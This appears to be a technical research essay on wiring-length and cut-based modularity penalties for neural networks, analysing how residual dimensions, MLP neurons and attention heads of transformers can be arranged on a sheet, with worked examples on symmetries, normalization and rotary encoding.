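The average includes both even cuts and lopsided ones, which separate a few neurons at the edge from all the others. It doesn't require choosing a number of groups. It also doesn't need a balance term like the volume in the n-cut, because one small cut near the edge isn't enough to make the average low, and most of the cuts along the line have to be small.

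The eigenvalue penalty is even closer to a wiring cost. For a graph in which neuron *i* has total connection strength *d*ᵢ, the second eigenvalue of the normalized Laplacian is the smallest possible value of

∑ |*w*|(*u*₁ − *u*₂)²

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the positions of the two neurons that a connection joins. The neurons may sit anywhere on a line, provided that ∑ *d*ᵢ*u*ᵢ = 0 and ∑ *d*ᵢ*u*ᵢ² = 1. So it is a wiring length with squared distances, measured after putting every neuron in its best position. The two conditions fix the centre and the spread of the neurons, which stops them from collapsing to a point. Penalizing three eigenvalues, as Filan and colleagues did, amounts to laying out the network in three dimensions. The neurons are free to bunch together, however, so two disconnected groups can each shrink to a point at no cost. BIMT's evenly spaced slots rule this out.

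### Four inputs and four outputs

A small network illustrates the differences. It has four inputs at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, and four outputs at the same positions. Every connection has weight 1, and only horizontal length counts.

In the first network, inputs 0 and 1 connect to outputs 0 and 1, and inputs 2 and 3 connect to outputs 2 and 3, forming two separate blocks of four connections. Each block has two vertical connections of length 0 and two connections of length 1, so the total wiring length of the network is 4. If the outputs are placed in the order 0, 2, 1, 3 and the connections stay the same, the wiring length doubles to 8, although the blocks are still separate.

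In another network, each input *i* connects to outputs *i* and *i* + 1, except that input 3 connects only to output 3. The seven connections form a diagonal band, a single chain with no separate modules. Three of them have length 1 and the rest have length 0, so the total wiring length is 3.

| Network | Cuts in the three gaps | Wiring length | Lowest n-cut for two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two blocks, outputs in order | 2, 0, 2 | 4 | 0 |
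| Two blocks, outputs ordered 0, 2, 1, 3 | 2, 4, 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Band | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.29 |

The wiring-length penalty is lowest for the band, even per connection, with an average length of 0.43 compared with 0.5 for the tidy blocks. The n-cut identifies the separate blocks in either order. A wiring-length penalty can therefore produce a network that is local without being modular, in which each neuron connects only to its neighbours and there is no obvious place to divide the network.

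The n-cut is also unreliable for bands. A band with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has 199 connections, and cutting the middle one gives an n-cut of 2/199, or about 0.01. This score suggests the band is almost perfectly modular, yet moving the boundary by a few neurons hardly changes it. A low n-cut means a good division exists, but many other divisions may be just as good.

### What each penalty can miss

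A wiring-length penalty also counts connections inside a module. If *m* inputs connect to *m* outputs in a full block, the average connection is about *m*/3 units long. In a block of 100 inputs and 100 outputs, that is about 33 units, whereas a connection between two neighbours on either side of a module boundary may be only 1 unit long. The penalty then weakens useful connections inside a large module more than the link between the two modules. A cut penalty with the right groups weakens the link more. The order of the modules also affects wiring length, because each module on a line has at most two neighbours and its connections to any others have to be longer.

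A cut penalty does not simplify the connections within a group, so a network could have four cleanly separated groups that are each still tangled inside. The n-cut can also be almost zero just because small groups of neurons are nearly disconnected from the rest, as Filan and colleagues found in some networks trained with a penalty on squared weights. Spectral clustering assigned groups to these fragments and left most of the network in one piece. Filan and colleagues retrained such networks until the n-cut was well above zero.

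### Computing cost and prior assumptions

With fixed distances, the wiring-length penalty takes about *n*² multiplications for an *n* × *n* matrix, and so does *C*. Passing a single token through the matrix takes about as many. Training processes thousands of tokens per step, so either penalty adds little computation, although BIMT's occasional swaps add some more. Eigenvalues take more computation. Filan and colleagues therefore tested their penalty only on networks of about 250 neurons, but later found that a coding problem had caused most of the computational load.

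*C* also requires researchers to decide in advance how many groups there are, how large they are and which neurons belong to each, while the eigenvalue penalty needs only a rough number of groups. Neurons in a trained model already have functions, and arbitrary groups don't match those functions, as Pythia's near-chance starting score indicates. Golechha and colleagues tried starting from groups found by spectral clustering, but the advantage disappeared during training.

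Liu and colleagues wanted to avoid specifying modules, because specifying them requires knowing how the problem divides into parts. Their penalty instead requires a geometry for the neurons, and it doesn't label any modules that appear. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) applies distance-weighted penalties to networks that learn by trial and error, and adds a separate step to extract the modules after training.

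### Shrinking and deleting weights

Halving every weight in a network halves its wiring length but leaves the n-cut and *C* unchanged, since both are ratios. Shrinking the weights usually changes the network's predictions, so the prediction loss limits how far they can shrink, but some rescalings leave the predictions unchanged.

One of them works on ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Halving such a neuron's incoming weights and bias while doubling its outgoing weights doesn't change the network's function. If the incoming connections contributed 8 to the wiring length and the outgoing ones 2, each side now contributes 4, so the total drops from 10 to 8. It can't drop further this way, because the total is lowest when the two sides are equal.

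The same rescaling can distort the n-cut much more. Suppose a neuron receives one connection from another group and sends one to its own group, both with weight 1. Half of its connection strength crosses between groups. Dividing the incoming weight by 10 and multiplying the outgoing one by 10 reduces that share to about 1% without changing what the network computes. To prevent this, Filan and colleagues rescaled each hidden neuron so that its incoming weights and bias had a fixed overall size, and adjusted its outgoing weights to compensate. Rescaling can distort *C* in the same way unless researchers fix the scale of each neuron.

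Normalization in a transformer creates a larger loophole for wiring length. If each block normalizes the residual stream before using it, and the model normalizes it again before the unembedding, then shrinking everything added to the stream by the same factor barely changes the output. The wiring-length penalty on the embedding, the attention output matrices and the second MLP matrices could therefore fall close to zero while the pattern of connections stayed the same. *C* would not change, because each matrix has its own score. The transformer that Liu and colleagues trained had no normalization, so it did not have this loophole.

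Deleting weights affects the measures differently. Removing any connection of nonzero length shortens the wiring. Removing half the connections at random halves the wiring length on average, but leaves *C* about the same if the groups are fixed. Removing a connection between groups lowers the n-cut, while removing one inside a group raises it. Random thinning still tends to lower the n-cut overall, because the clustering algorithm can form new groups that fit the remaining connections.

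Dividing the wiring length by the sum of absolute weights gives the average length of a connection, which doesn't change when all the weights shrink by the same factor. Deleting connections at random also leaves this average roughly the same, as long as the neurons stay in place. But swapping neurons' positions can usually shorten the connections of a sparse network more than those of a dense one, just as clustering finds better groups in a sparse network. A fair baseline would therefore be a network with the same weights in shuffled order, rearranged by the same number of swaps.

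## Where can the residual dimensions be placed?

All blocks of a transformer must order the residual dimensions the same way. Liu and colleagues attribute this constraint to the skip connections, which carry the residual stream around each part of a block.

Verma and Elbayad (2024), in *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, derived the same rule to line up two separately trained language models before averaging their weights. If the stream holds *x* and the attention part adds *y*, the next part receives *x* + *y*. Reordering that sum requires reordering both *x* and *y* in the same way, and *x* came from the block before, so every block must share one order, from the embedding to the unembedding. Verma and Elbayad also tried a separate order for each part of each block, but only as a comparison, because it changes what the network computes. A single order leaves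 less freedom for matching two models, as they point out, and also less for shortening wires.

### What a swap of two dimensions changes

Swapping two residual dimensions exchanges weights in the embedding, the unembedding and six matrices per block. The query, key, value and first MLP matrices read from the stream, and the attention output and second MLP matrices write to it. If the stream has *n* dimensions and each MLP has 4*n* neurons, as is common, a residual dimension has 12*n* connections in every block, while an MLP neuron has 2*n* in all. With 4,096 dimensions and 32 blocks, a residual dimension has about 1.6 million connections across the blocks and an MLP neuron has 8,192.

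Liu and colleagues don't write out the cost of such a swap, but it follows from their penalty. Let *c*(*i*, *p*, *ℓ*) be the sideways wiring length of dimension *i* in block *ℓ* when the dimension sits at position *p*:

*c*(*i*, *p*, *ℓ*) = *A* ∑ |*w*||*p* − *x*|

The sum runs over the connections of dimension *i* in that block, and *x* is the position of the neuron at the other end. If dimension *a* moves from *p* to *q* and dimension *b* from *q* to *p*, the total wiring length changes by

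Δ = ∑ [*c*(*a*, *q*, *ℓ*) + *c*(*b*, *p*, *ℓ*) − *c*(*a*, *p*, *ℓ*) − *c*(*b*, *q*, *ℓ*)]

where the sum runs over all the blocks, with the embedding and unembedding as two extra terms. The vertical distances cancel. BIMT makes the swap only if Δ is negative.

Suppose *A* = 2, dimension *a* sits at 0.3, and dimension *b*, which is idle, sits at 0.5, so the two places are 0.4 units apart. Dimension *a* connects to an MLP neuron at 0.5 with weight 1.5 in block 1, and to an MLP neuron at 0.3 with weight 2 in block 2. Swapping the two dimensions would save 0.6 in block 1 and add 0.8 in block 2, so Δ is +0.2 and they stay where they are.

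If the other dimensions didn't take up any places, the best position for a dimension would be the weighted median of everything it connects to, the point with no more than half of the dimension's connection strength on either side. Moving a dimension that has strong connections all over the sheet does little to reduce the wiring-length penalty.

In the example, the neuron in block 1 could move to 0.3 instead, because each block has its own order of MLP neurons. Conflicts that remain after such moves arise because blocks combine the dimensions in different ways. For example, four dimensions might sit one unit apart, with all weights equal to 1. In block 1, one neuron reads dimensions 1 and 2 and another reads 3 and 4. In block 2, one neuron reads 1 and 3 and another reads 2 and 4. Each neuron sits between its two dimensions, so its wiring is as long as the distance between them. In the order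 1, 2, 3, 4, the wiring is 2 units long in block 1 and 4 in block 2, for a total of 6. No other shared order gives a lower total, but a separate order for each block would reduce it to 4.

An assignment algorithm is a better way to search for the order than swaps. No trainable matrix joins one residual dimension to another, so if the heads and MLP neurons stay in place, the wiring penalty for putting a dimension in a given slot doesn't depend on how the others are arranged. Finding the best order is then an assignment problem, like giving each of *n* workers one of *n* jobs, which standard algorithms solve exactly in roughly *n*³ steps. Verma and Elbayad use such an algorithm to match features between models. An order found this way would be the best one only for the current positions of the heads and MLP neurons, so the whole layout could still get stuck in a local optimum.

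### What makes a residual dimension meaningful

MLP neurons are natural to place because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. It doesn't do this to the residual dimensions. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as having no "privileged basis", meaning that rotating it, together with all the matrices that interact with it, doesn't change the model's behaviour.

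Without normalization, the freedom is wider still. Take any invertible matrix *M*, multiply every writing matrix by *M*, and multiply every reading matrix by its inverse. The two cancel wherever a later layer reads what an earlier one wrote:

(*W*read *M*⁻¹)(*M* *W*write) = *W*read *W*write

Each dimension of the new stream can mix all the old ones, so "dimension 7" is an arbitrary direction as far as the network's function goes. Giving it a place on a sheet would be pointless.

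The penalty changes this because a sum of absolute weights depends on the axes. If a neuron writes to one dimension with weight 1, its plain L1 penalty is 1. After a rotation by 45 degrees, it writes to two dimensions with weight 0.71 each, and the penalty rises to 1.41. The sum of squared weights is 1 in both cases, so an ordinary penalty on squared weights doesn't favor either version.

There is some evidence that training responds to this. Earlier researchers who studied networks that do modular addition needed extra analysis to find the rings in which the networks arranged the numbers. In the fully connected network that Liu and colleagues trained with BIMT, the rings lined up with individual embedding dimensions, which they think is probably due to the L1 penalty on the embedding. Positions don't seem to be necessary for this alignment. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable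 circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues forced most weights to zero without giving neurons positions, and still found residual dimensions with a recognizable meaning, including one whose value tracked how deeply a list in Python code was nested.

Swaps can reorder the dimensions but can't rotate them. If a feature is spread equally over dimensions 5 and 20, a swap can bring the two closer together, but the feature still occupies both. Ordinary training has to concentrate it in one, which it can do because a small rotation towards one axis lowers the L1 part of the penalty without affecting the predictions. But a stream of 32 dimensions can rotate in 496 independent ways, and a rotation that concentrates one feature may spread out another. Training could therefore settle on axes that no small rotation improves, even though a very different set would have a lower penalty.

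### The optimizer also favours the axes

*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) found that the axes matter even without a wiring penalty. In a language model with 200 million parameters, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 residual dimensions in a typical layer sometimes took extreme values. If the axes were arbitrary, large features should be spread thinly over many dimensions.

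They then trained models with fixed random rotations wherever a layer read from or wrote to the stream. These models performed as well as the original, and the extreme values disappeared from the stream. But when all the layers shared one rotation, the extreme values remained in the coordinates the layers used for their own computations. They ruled out normalization and, with less certainty, rounding errors, and provisionally attributed the extreme values to Adam, a standard optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, using running averages of that weight's gradient and squared gradient.

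Later work supports them. The online post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reports that a 12-million-parameter model trained with plain gradient descent had no special axes. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) describes a version of Adam that computes its averages in rotated coordinates, which practically eliminated the extreme values.

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) explains why rotation affects training with Adam, which squares each entry of the gradient separately. Reordering the entries only reorders the squares, and flipping signs leaves them unchanged, but rotating the gradient changes their values. Plain gradient descent and Muon, a newer optimizer, follow an equivalent path from any rotated starting point. Singh's transformer experiments rotate only the queries and keys inside attention heads, but the same reasoning applies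 to the residual stream.

The axes may help Adam. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024), Adam performed worse in randomly rotated coordinates, and rotating all the parameters together hurt performance more than rotating within each layer separately. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah saw no such loss, but they rotated only the residual stream, and the optimizer still updated the weights in their usual coordinates.

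Liu and colleagues trained with Adam, so the penalty may not be the only source of meaningful axes in their transformer. A test could compare runs with and without the penalty under Muon or plain gradient descent. Adam also complicates the swaps slightly, because a swap is neutral for the rest of training only if Adam's running averages move with the weights. Otherwise, each of the two swapped dimensions trains for a while with step sizes suited to the other.

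The table shows which changes of basis leave each item unchanged. The entries for networks assume that the normalization's learned scaling factors are already part of the neighbouring matrices.

| | Changes of the residual basis that make no difference |
|---|---|
| Function, no normalization | any invertible change |
| Function, RMSNorm | rotations and reflections |
| Function, LayerNorm | rotations and reflections that keep the average separate |
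| Training with Adam | reordering and sign flips |
| Plain L1 | reordering and sign flips |
| Wiring length | sign flips |

### Why distance through the layers is free

A skip connection multiplies each number in the residual stream by exactly 1. Liu and colleagues penalize only matrices of trainable weights, so their penalty leaves out skip connections. Including them wouldn't affect training, because a fixed weight times a fixed length only adds a constant to the loss.

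As a result, sending a signal across 30 blocks costs no more than sending it to the next one. Suppose a neuron at *x*₁ writes to a residual dimension at *r*, and a neuron at *x*₂ in some later block reads it. If both weights are 1, the wiring length is

*A*|*x*₁ − *r*| + *A*|*r* − *x*₂| + 2*y*∗

The penalty doesn't depend on the number of blocks in between. In a plain network, a signal that crosses 30 layers needs a chain of 30 connections. With *y*∗ = 0.5 and weights of 1, the vertical part of that chain adds 15 to the penalty, compared with 1 in the transformer.

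Elhage and colleagues (2021) call such a link a "virtual weight", the product of one layer's writing matrix and a later layer's reading matrix. Virtual weights connect every layer to all later ones through the same narrow stream. At the midpoint of a 50-layer model, there are about 100 times as many MLP neurons in the earlier layers as the stream has dimensions, and about as many in the later layers. Most dimensions probably have to serve many unrelated neurons, so their positions are compromises.

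The penalty therefore encourages neurons that work together to have similar horizontal positions, but not to sit in neighbouring blocks. A module could be a narrow vertical strip with some neurons in block 1, some in block 30 and none in between. To make modules compact in depth as well, a researcher could penalize the virtual weights. A model with 32 blocks has 64 attention and MLP parts, which make 2,016 pairs, and computing this extra penalty would take at least one matrix product for each pair.

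### What normalization does to the penalty

LayerNorm, the older of the two common kinds of normalization, subtracts the average of a token's numbers and divides the results by the numbers' standard deviation. It then multiplies each dimension by a learned factor, the gain, and adds a learned bias. The dimensions can still be reordered because, as Verma and Elbayad explain, their gains and biases can move with them.

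Liu and colleagues write that removing LayerNorm worked fine for a two-layer transformer, and they leave a more principled solution for later. They don't explain how LayerNorm conflicts with sparsity, but one way is that it can make zero values nonzero. In a residual stream with four dimensions, for example, LayerNorm turns a token's values of 4, 0, 0 and 0 into about 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58 before applying the gains and biases. The three dimensions that were zero now send a signal to every neuron that reads them.

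RMSNorm, the simpler kind, skips the subtraction and divides the numbers by their root mean square, which is 2 here. The result is 2, 0, 0 and 0, so idle dimensions stay at zero. Gao and colleagues chose it for their sparse transformers so that zero would keep its special meaning. It also let them merge the gains into the neighbouring matrices without changing the number of nonzero weights. Merging LayerNorm's subtraction would subtract the average of each row in the reading matrix from every weight in that row, so a row with a single nonzero weight would have no zeros left.

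RMSNorm also divides out the overall size of the stream, so all the writing weights can still shrink together, which makes the wiring look short. Shrinking them also weakens the penalty relative to the prediction loss. If all the writing weights are a tenth of their former size, changing one of them by 0.01 affects the normalized stream ten times as much as before. The gradient of the prediction loss on each writing weight is then ten times as large, while that of the penalty is still λ*d*, so long connections that the penalty would have removed can remain.

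Gains open another loophole on the reading side. A gain multiplies one dimension by one number, so the rule that Liu and colleagues use wouldn't penalize it, because it isn't a matrix. Doubling a gain and halving all the weights that read the dimension through it halves the penalty on those weights and leaves the output the same.

Both loopholes look easy to close. Researchers could merge the gains into the reading matrices before computing the penalty, and rescale all the writing weights by a common factor after each training step to keep their total size constant. No one has tested either the loopholes or the fixes.

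Depth also causes a problem, because the residual stream grows roughly exponentially from layer to layer in several language models, according to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024). The writing matrices grow at a similar rate, while the reading matrices stay about the same size. If the stream doubles in size between two blocks, the later block needs weights twice as large to have the same influence, so an equally important connection incurs twice the penalty. A single λ for the whole model would therefore thin out the writing matrices of late blocks most, for reasons unrelated to length.

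### Other ways to place the stream

The simplest layout, which Liu and colleagues use, gives each residual dimension one position shared by all blocks. Each block's wiring could be shorter if the dimensions were ordered separately for that block.

A researcher could instead give each dimension a different position in every block. This wouldn't change the network's function, because the weights can stay the same. But a signal could then enter the stream on the left in one block and leave it on the right in the next without the penalty counting the distance between them. The measured wiring would be short, even though a drawing of the network would need long lines between the blocks to show where each dimension went. Separate maps for each layer are common in models that only reward neighbouring units for responding alike, as AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discovering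 Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*. Those models don't penalize wiring length, so this problem doesn't affect them.

The wiring penalty could also include the distance each dimension moves between blocks. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) lets the order of the stream's dimensions differ between layers and redefines the skip connection to reorder them. In the example with four dimensions, separate orders save 2 units of wire, but dimensions 2 and 3 each move one unit between the blocks. If the penalty treats each move like a connection of the same length with weight 1, the two moves cancel the saving. A smaller penalty on moves would allow some reordering but keep large jumps rare.

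AlKhamissi and colleagues use a learned projection onto a sheet, with a spatial smoothness loss. The projection avoids the question of which axes to place, because each point on the sheet can be a mixture of residual dimensions. But the projection is itself a set of connections, so a wiring-length penalty that left it out would miss any long wires in it. A drawing of the sheet would also show these mixtures instead of the dimensions that the model's own matrices use.

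Restricting the projection to a rotation would remove both drawbacks. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) aligns two transformers by applying one rotation or reflection to the whole residual stream. For wiring, the rotation would instead be chosen to minimize the penalty. With RMSNorm or no normalization, the matrices can absorb the rotation completely, leaving an ordinary transformer with the same function but new residual dimensions. Swaps or an assignment algorithm could then order those dimensions. The rotation would be most useful for an already trained model, because its residual dimensions formed without any wiring penalty.

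## Where can attention heads and MLP neurons be placed?

MLP neurons are the easiest part of a transformer to place, since the neurons in each block can go in any order. They connect only to residual dimensions, so if the positions of those dimensions are fixed, finding the best order for an MLP layer is another assignment problem. A researcher could solve these problems block by block, then reorder the residual dimensions, and repeat. No step can lengthen the wiring, but the process may not find the best layout.

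BIMT spaces every row evenly across the full width of the sheet, and an MLP row usually has four slots for every slot in the residual stream, so several neurons that serve the same dimension can sit almost directly above it.

Many recent language models use gated MLPs, in which each unit multiplies two numbers. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, writes out the common type, SwiGLU. If *x* holds a token's residual values, a unit without biases computes

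σ(*x* · *g*) × (*x* · *u*)

Here σ is the same function as in the formula networks of Liu and colleagues, *g* holds the unit's gate weights, and *u* holds its value weights. A third set of weights carries the product back to the stream, so a gated unit has three connections to each residual dimension instead of two. It can still go anywhere in its row, as long as all three sets of weights move together. For example, if one unit has a gate of 2 and a value of 5, and another has a gate of 0 and a value of 7, their products are 10 and 0. Exchanging only the value weights would change the products to 14 and 0.

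### Swaps inside attention

In attention layers, Liu and colleagues let BIMT swap two neurons in the same head or two whole heads in the same layer, but not individual neurons from different heads.

A query dimension also has to move with its key dimension, which this rule leaves out. Suppose a head has two query dimensions with values 1 and 2 for one token, and two key dimensions with values 3 and 4 for another. The score is 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11. Swapping only the query dimensions changes it to 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, while swapping the query and key dimensions together leaves it at 11. Value dimensions can be reordered separately, as long as the output matrix is reordered to match.

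In a layer with 4 heads of 8 value dimensions, the dimensions within each head can be ordered in 8! = 40,320 ways and the heads in 4! = 24 ways, which gives 40,320⁴ × 24, or about 6 × 10¹⁹, orders in total. A layer of 32 MLP neurons has 32!, or about 2.6 × 10³⁵, possible orders, so the rules for attention allow only about one in 4 × 10¹⁵ of the orders available to free neurons. The transformer that Liu and colleagues trained had one head per layer, so this restriction didn't affect it.

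### Rotary encoding and shared keys

Many language models use rotary position encoding, which makes a head's scores depend on how far apart two tokens are. It groups the dimensions of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position in the text. Each pair rotates at its own rate.

*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui et al., 2026) proves which changes to the weights preserve an attention layer's function, apart from rare special cases. Without rotary encoding, a head's queries can be multiplied by any invertible matrix if its keys are multiplied by the matching inverse. With rotary encoding, the queries and keys can only be rotated and scaled within each pair of dimensions that the encoding rotates together. Rotary encoding does not restrict the changes allowed to the value and output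 matrices.

Two rotary pairs can't trade places by exchanging weights, because they rotate at different rates. The two dimensions within a pair can trade places only if one of them also changes sign. For example, suppose the query is (1, 2), the key is (3, 4), and the distance between the tokens rotates the key by 90 degrees to (−4, 3). The score is 2. If the query and key both swap their entries, the query is (2, 1), the key rotates from (4, 3) to (−3, 4), and the score is −2. If the first entry of each also changes sign, the query is (−2, 1), the key rotates from (−4, 3) to (−3, −4), and the score is 2 again. The sign change doesn't affect the wiring length, which depends only on absolute weights. A head with 8 query dimensions therefore has 2⁴ = 16 possible orders on the query-key side instead of 8! = 40,320.

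Another common design, grouped-query attention, saves memory by letting several query heads share one set of keys and values. If the shared key dimensions are reordered, the dimensions of every query head in the group must be reordered in the same way. *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (2025) therefore aligns two models using one rotation for all the queries and keys in a group, and another for the shared values and their output matrices.

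Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, counts the independent ways to change a layer's queries and keys without changing its function in Llama-2-70B, a language model from Meta. Each layer has 64 query heads of 128 dimensions, divided into 8 groups. With separate keys for every head and no rotary encoding, there would be 1,048,576 independent changes. Sharing keys within each group reduces this number to 131,072, and adding rotary encoding leaves 1,024 by Morrow's formula. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) also covers the extreme case where all the heads in a layer share one key matrix, so any rotation has to apply to the whole layer.

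Sharing also makes good positions harder to find. A value dimension in Llama-2-70B reads from 8,192 residual dimensions, and eight heads each write it back through their own output weights. It therefore has 73,728 connections, compared with 16,384 without sharing, and its position has to suit all eight heads. Query heads can swap places only within their group, and whole groups can swap with each other, so the 64 heads have about 3 × 10⁴¹ possible orders instead of about 10⁸⁹.

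### Moving positions instead of weights

All these restrictions apply to swaps that move weights. In BIMT, a neuron's index in the weight matrix determines its position on the sheet and, in attention, its head, so swapping two neurons means exchanging the weights at their indices.

A researcher could instead leave the weights in place and keep the positions in a separate table. For two MLP neurons, swapping their entries in the table shortens the wiring as much as exchanging their weights. In attention, the table allows many more swaps, because the network doesn't use the positions to compute its output and so changing them can't alter its function. A dimension of head 1 can be placed among the dimensions of head 2 and still belong to head 1. Rotary pairs can go anywhere, since each keeps its own rate of rotation. Adam's running averages also stay with the right weights.

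Keeping a head's dimensions together is therefore a design choice that the network's function doesn't require. BIMT's rule for swaps implicitly keeps them together.

### The cost of one block

Liu and colleagues give the wiring length only for fully connected networks, but their rules for transformers determine it for a whole block. As before, the length of a connection between sideways positions *x* and *x*′ is

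*D*(*x*, *x*′) = *A*|*x* − *x*′| + *y*∗

Let residual dimension *i* sit at *r*ᵢ and MLP neuron *j* at *m*ⱼ. Number the head dimensions of all the heads in one list, and let query-key pair *e* sit at *p*ₑ and value dimension *e* at *s*ₑ. The block then adds the following to the penalty, before multiplication by λ:

∑ (|*q*ᵢₑ| + |*k*ᵢₑ|) *D*(*r*ᵢ, *p*ₑ)
+ ∑ (|*v*ᵢₑ| + |*o*ₑᵢ|) *D*(*r*ᵢ, *s*ₑ)
+ ∑ (|*u*ᵢⱼ| + |*w*ⱼᵢ|) *D*(*r*ᵢ, *m*ⱼ)
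+ *y*∗ ∑ |*b*|

The letters *q*, *k*, *v* and *o* stand for the query, key, value and output weights, *u* and *w* for the weights into and out of the MLP neurons, and *b* for the biases. Each sum runs over all its indices. A gated MLP adds |*g*ᵢⱼ| inside the third bracket. With *n* residual dimensions, *n* head dimensions and 4*n* ungated MLP neurons, the first three lines cover 12*n*² weights.

The formula doesn't include which head a dimension belongs to, so the penalty doesn't favor keeping a head's dimensions together. It also doesn't include the distance between a query dimension and its key dimension, so here they share the position *p*ₑ. Suppose a query dimension reads the stream at 0.1 and its key dimension reads it at 0.9, both with weight 1. With *A* = 2 and a shared position, the sideways wiring is 1.6 units long. If the two could have separate positions, each would move next to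 its own input and the sideways length would fall to zero, even though the head would still compare information from opposite sides of the sheet.

Some of the biases are redundant. Morrow shows that a key bias has no effect on attention, because it adds the same amount to all the scores that the softmax compares. The penalty can remove key biases without harming predictions. (This doesn't hold with rotary encoding, where the added amount varies with the distance between tokens.) Value biases only add a constant to the residual stream, which the output bias could also supply, so the penalty favours whichever adds less to it. If a value dimension writes to five residual dimensions with weight 1, a value bias of 1 shifts all five by 1 and adds *y*∗ to the penalty, while five output biases of 1 would add 5*y*∗.

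### A point, a strip or scattered dimensions

The dimensions of an attention head can all sit at one point, fill a strip of neighbouring slots, or go wherever their wiring is shortest.

A layer with two heads illustrates the difference. Each head has two value dimensions, and there are four slots at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3. One dimension of the first head reads from and writes to the stream at 0, and the other does so at 2. The second head's dimensions do the same at 1 and 3. All weights are 1, and only sideways length counts.

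If each head is a single point, the first head could be at 1 and the second at 2. Each of the four dimensions is then 1 unit from its place in the stream and has two connections, so the total wiring length is 8. No other pair of points gives a lower total. With strips, the first head takes slots 0 and 1, and the second takes slots 2 and 3. The dimensions that connect to the stream at 0 and 3 are then in the same positions as their places in the stream, but the other two are each 1 unit away, so the total is 4. If the dimensions can scatter, the two heads' dimensions alternate along the row and the total is 0.

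| Layout | Wiring length in the example | Orders for 4 heads of 8 value dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Point | 8 | 24 |
| Strip | 4 | 6 × 10¹⁹ |
| Scattered | 0 | 2.6 × 10³⁵ |

The scattered layout has the shortest wiring partly because the penalty ignores connections within a head that have no trainable weights, however long they are. Every query-key pair in a head contributes to the same attention scores, and the resulting attention probabilities apply to all the head's value dimensions. Cutting out one region of a scattered layout would probably remove parts of many heads and leave none of them working properly.

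One compromise is to let a head's dimensions scatter but add a small penalty, such as μ times each dimension's distance from the centre of its head. In the example, this adds 2μ to the strips and 4μ to the scattered layout. The scattered layout then has the lower total penalty if μ is below 2, and the strips do if μ is above 2.

The choice between a point and a strip matters less when a layer has more heads. In a layer with 32 heads, each strip covers 1/32 of the sheet, which is about 0.06 units wide with *A* = 2. Reordering the dimensions inside a head can then hardly change the length of any connection when *y*∗ is 0.5. Treating the head as a point loses little and makes a drawing much simpler, because a model with 32 such layers has 1,024 heads but 131,072 value dimensions if each head has 128.

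With a single head, the strip covers the whole sheet, so strips and scattered dimensions are the same layout. Liu and colleagues' transformer therefore provides no evidence about which is better. Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch (2025) also used a single head per layer in *Topoformer*, another spatially arranged transformer, to avoid splitting the layout across heads.

Strips also make it easier to search for a good order. While the residual dimensions stay fixed, a researcher can find the best internal order for each head in each possible strip, then use those results to assign the heads to strips. For 32 heads, this means solving 1,024 small assignment problems for the query-key pairs, another 1,024 for the values, and then one for the heads. The result is the best possible arrangement in strips. If BIMT's swap of two whole heads keeps the order inside each head, it can miss swaps that would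 shorten the wiring after some reordering within the heads.

### Rescaling queries and keys

The dimensions of an attention head are less clearly defined than MLP neurons. *GaugeQuant* (2026) points out that the weights can't fully absorb a rotation that mixes MLP neurons. They can, however, absorb one that mixes a head's value dimensions or, without rotary encoding, its query and key dimensions. So these head dimensions, like the residual dimensions, have no special axes except those that the penalty and the optimizer favour.

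Scaling is the simplest case. Kim multiplies a head's query weights by a number *c* and its key weights by 1/*c*, with the biases scaled to match, which changes the wiring length but not the model's predictions. As with ReLU neurons, the wiring length is lowest when the two sides contribute equally. If the queries contribute *a* and the keys contribute *b*, rescaling can reduce the total from *a* + *b* to 2√(*ab*). For example, contributions of 9 and 1 become 3 each. The same rescaling works between value and output weights, and between the value weights of a gated MLP unit and its outgoing weights.

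Training with the penalty should produce this reduction, since it doesn't increase the prediction loss. In a fully trained BIMT transformer without rotary encoding, the query weights and bias for each head dimension should therefore contribute as much to the penalty as the key weights and bias. Checking this would be an easy way to test whether training has converged.

The imbalance is probably small in models trained without the penalty. In the eight public models Kim checked, the scaling factors needed to balance the paired matrices were between 0.837 and 1.077. Kim balanced overall size rather than wiring length, but if wiring length is similarly unbalanced, rescaling whole matrices would reduce it by less than 2%.

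Even so, the scale can affect decisions about which parts of a network matter. Kim scaled the weights of one trained text classifier in two ways that gave identical predictions, then removed 22 attention heads from each version based on the size of their gradients. The two selections differed in only four heads, but accuracy after removal was 50.92% in one version and 94.84% in the other. BIMT chooses which neurons to try swapping based on their absolute weights, which also change with the scale.

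Rescaling also weakens the penalty on long connections. Suppose a query dimension reads from the left edge of the sheet, its key dimension reads from the right edge, and the product of their weights must be 1. If the pair sits at the left edge, with *A* = 2 and *y*∗ = 0.5, the query connection is 0.5 units long and the key connection is 2.5. With both weights at 1, the wiring length is 3. Raising the query weight to about 2.24 and lowering the key weight to about 0.45 keeps the product at 1 and reduces the wiring length to 2.24.

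If both inputs were at the left edge, the total would be 1. The penalty for comparing information across the whole sheet is therefore only 2.24 times the penalty for comparing it in one place, whereas the penalty for a single connection across the sheet is 5 times that for a vertical one. In general, rescaling reduces the ratio from 1 + *A*/*y*∗ to its square root. Researchers who want short links through the heads may need a larger *A* than they would for a plain network.

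### Penalizing the combined matrices

A penalty on the product of the query and key matrices would avoid the problem of scale. Without rotary encoding or biases, the two matrices affect the scores only through

*M* = *W*query *W*keyᵀ

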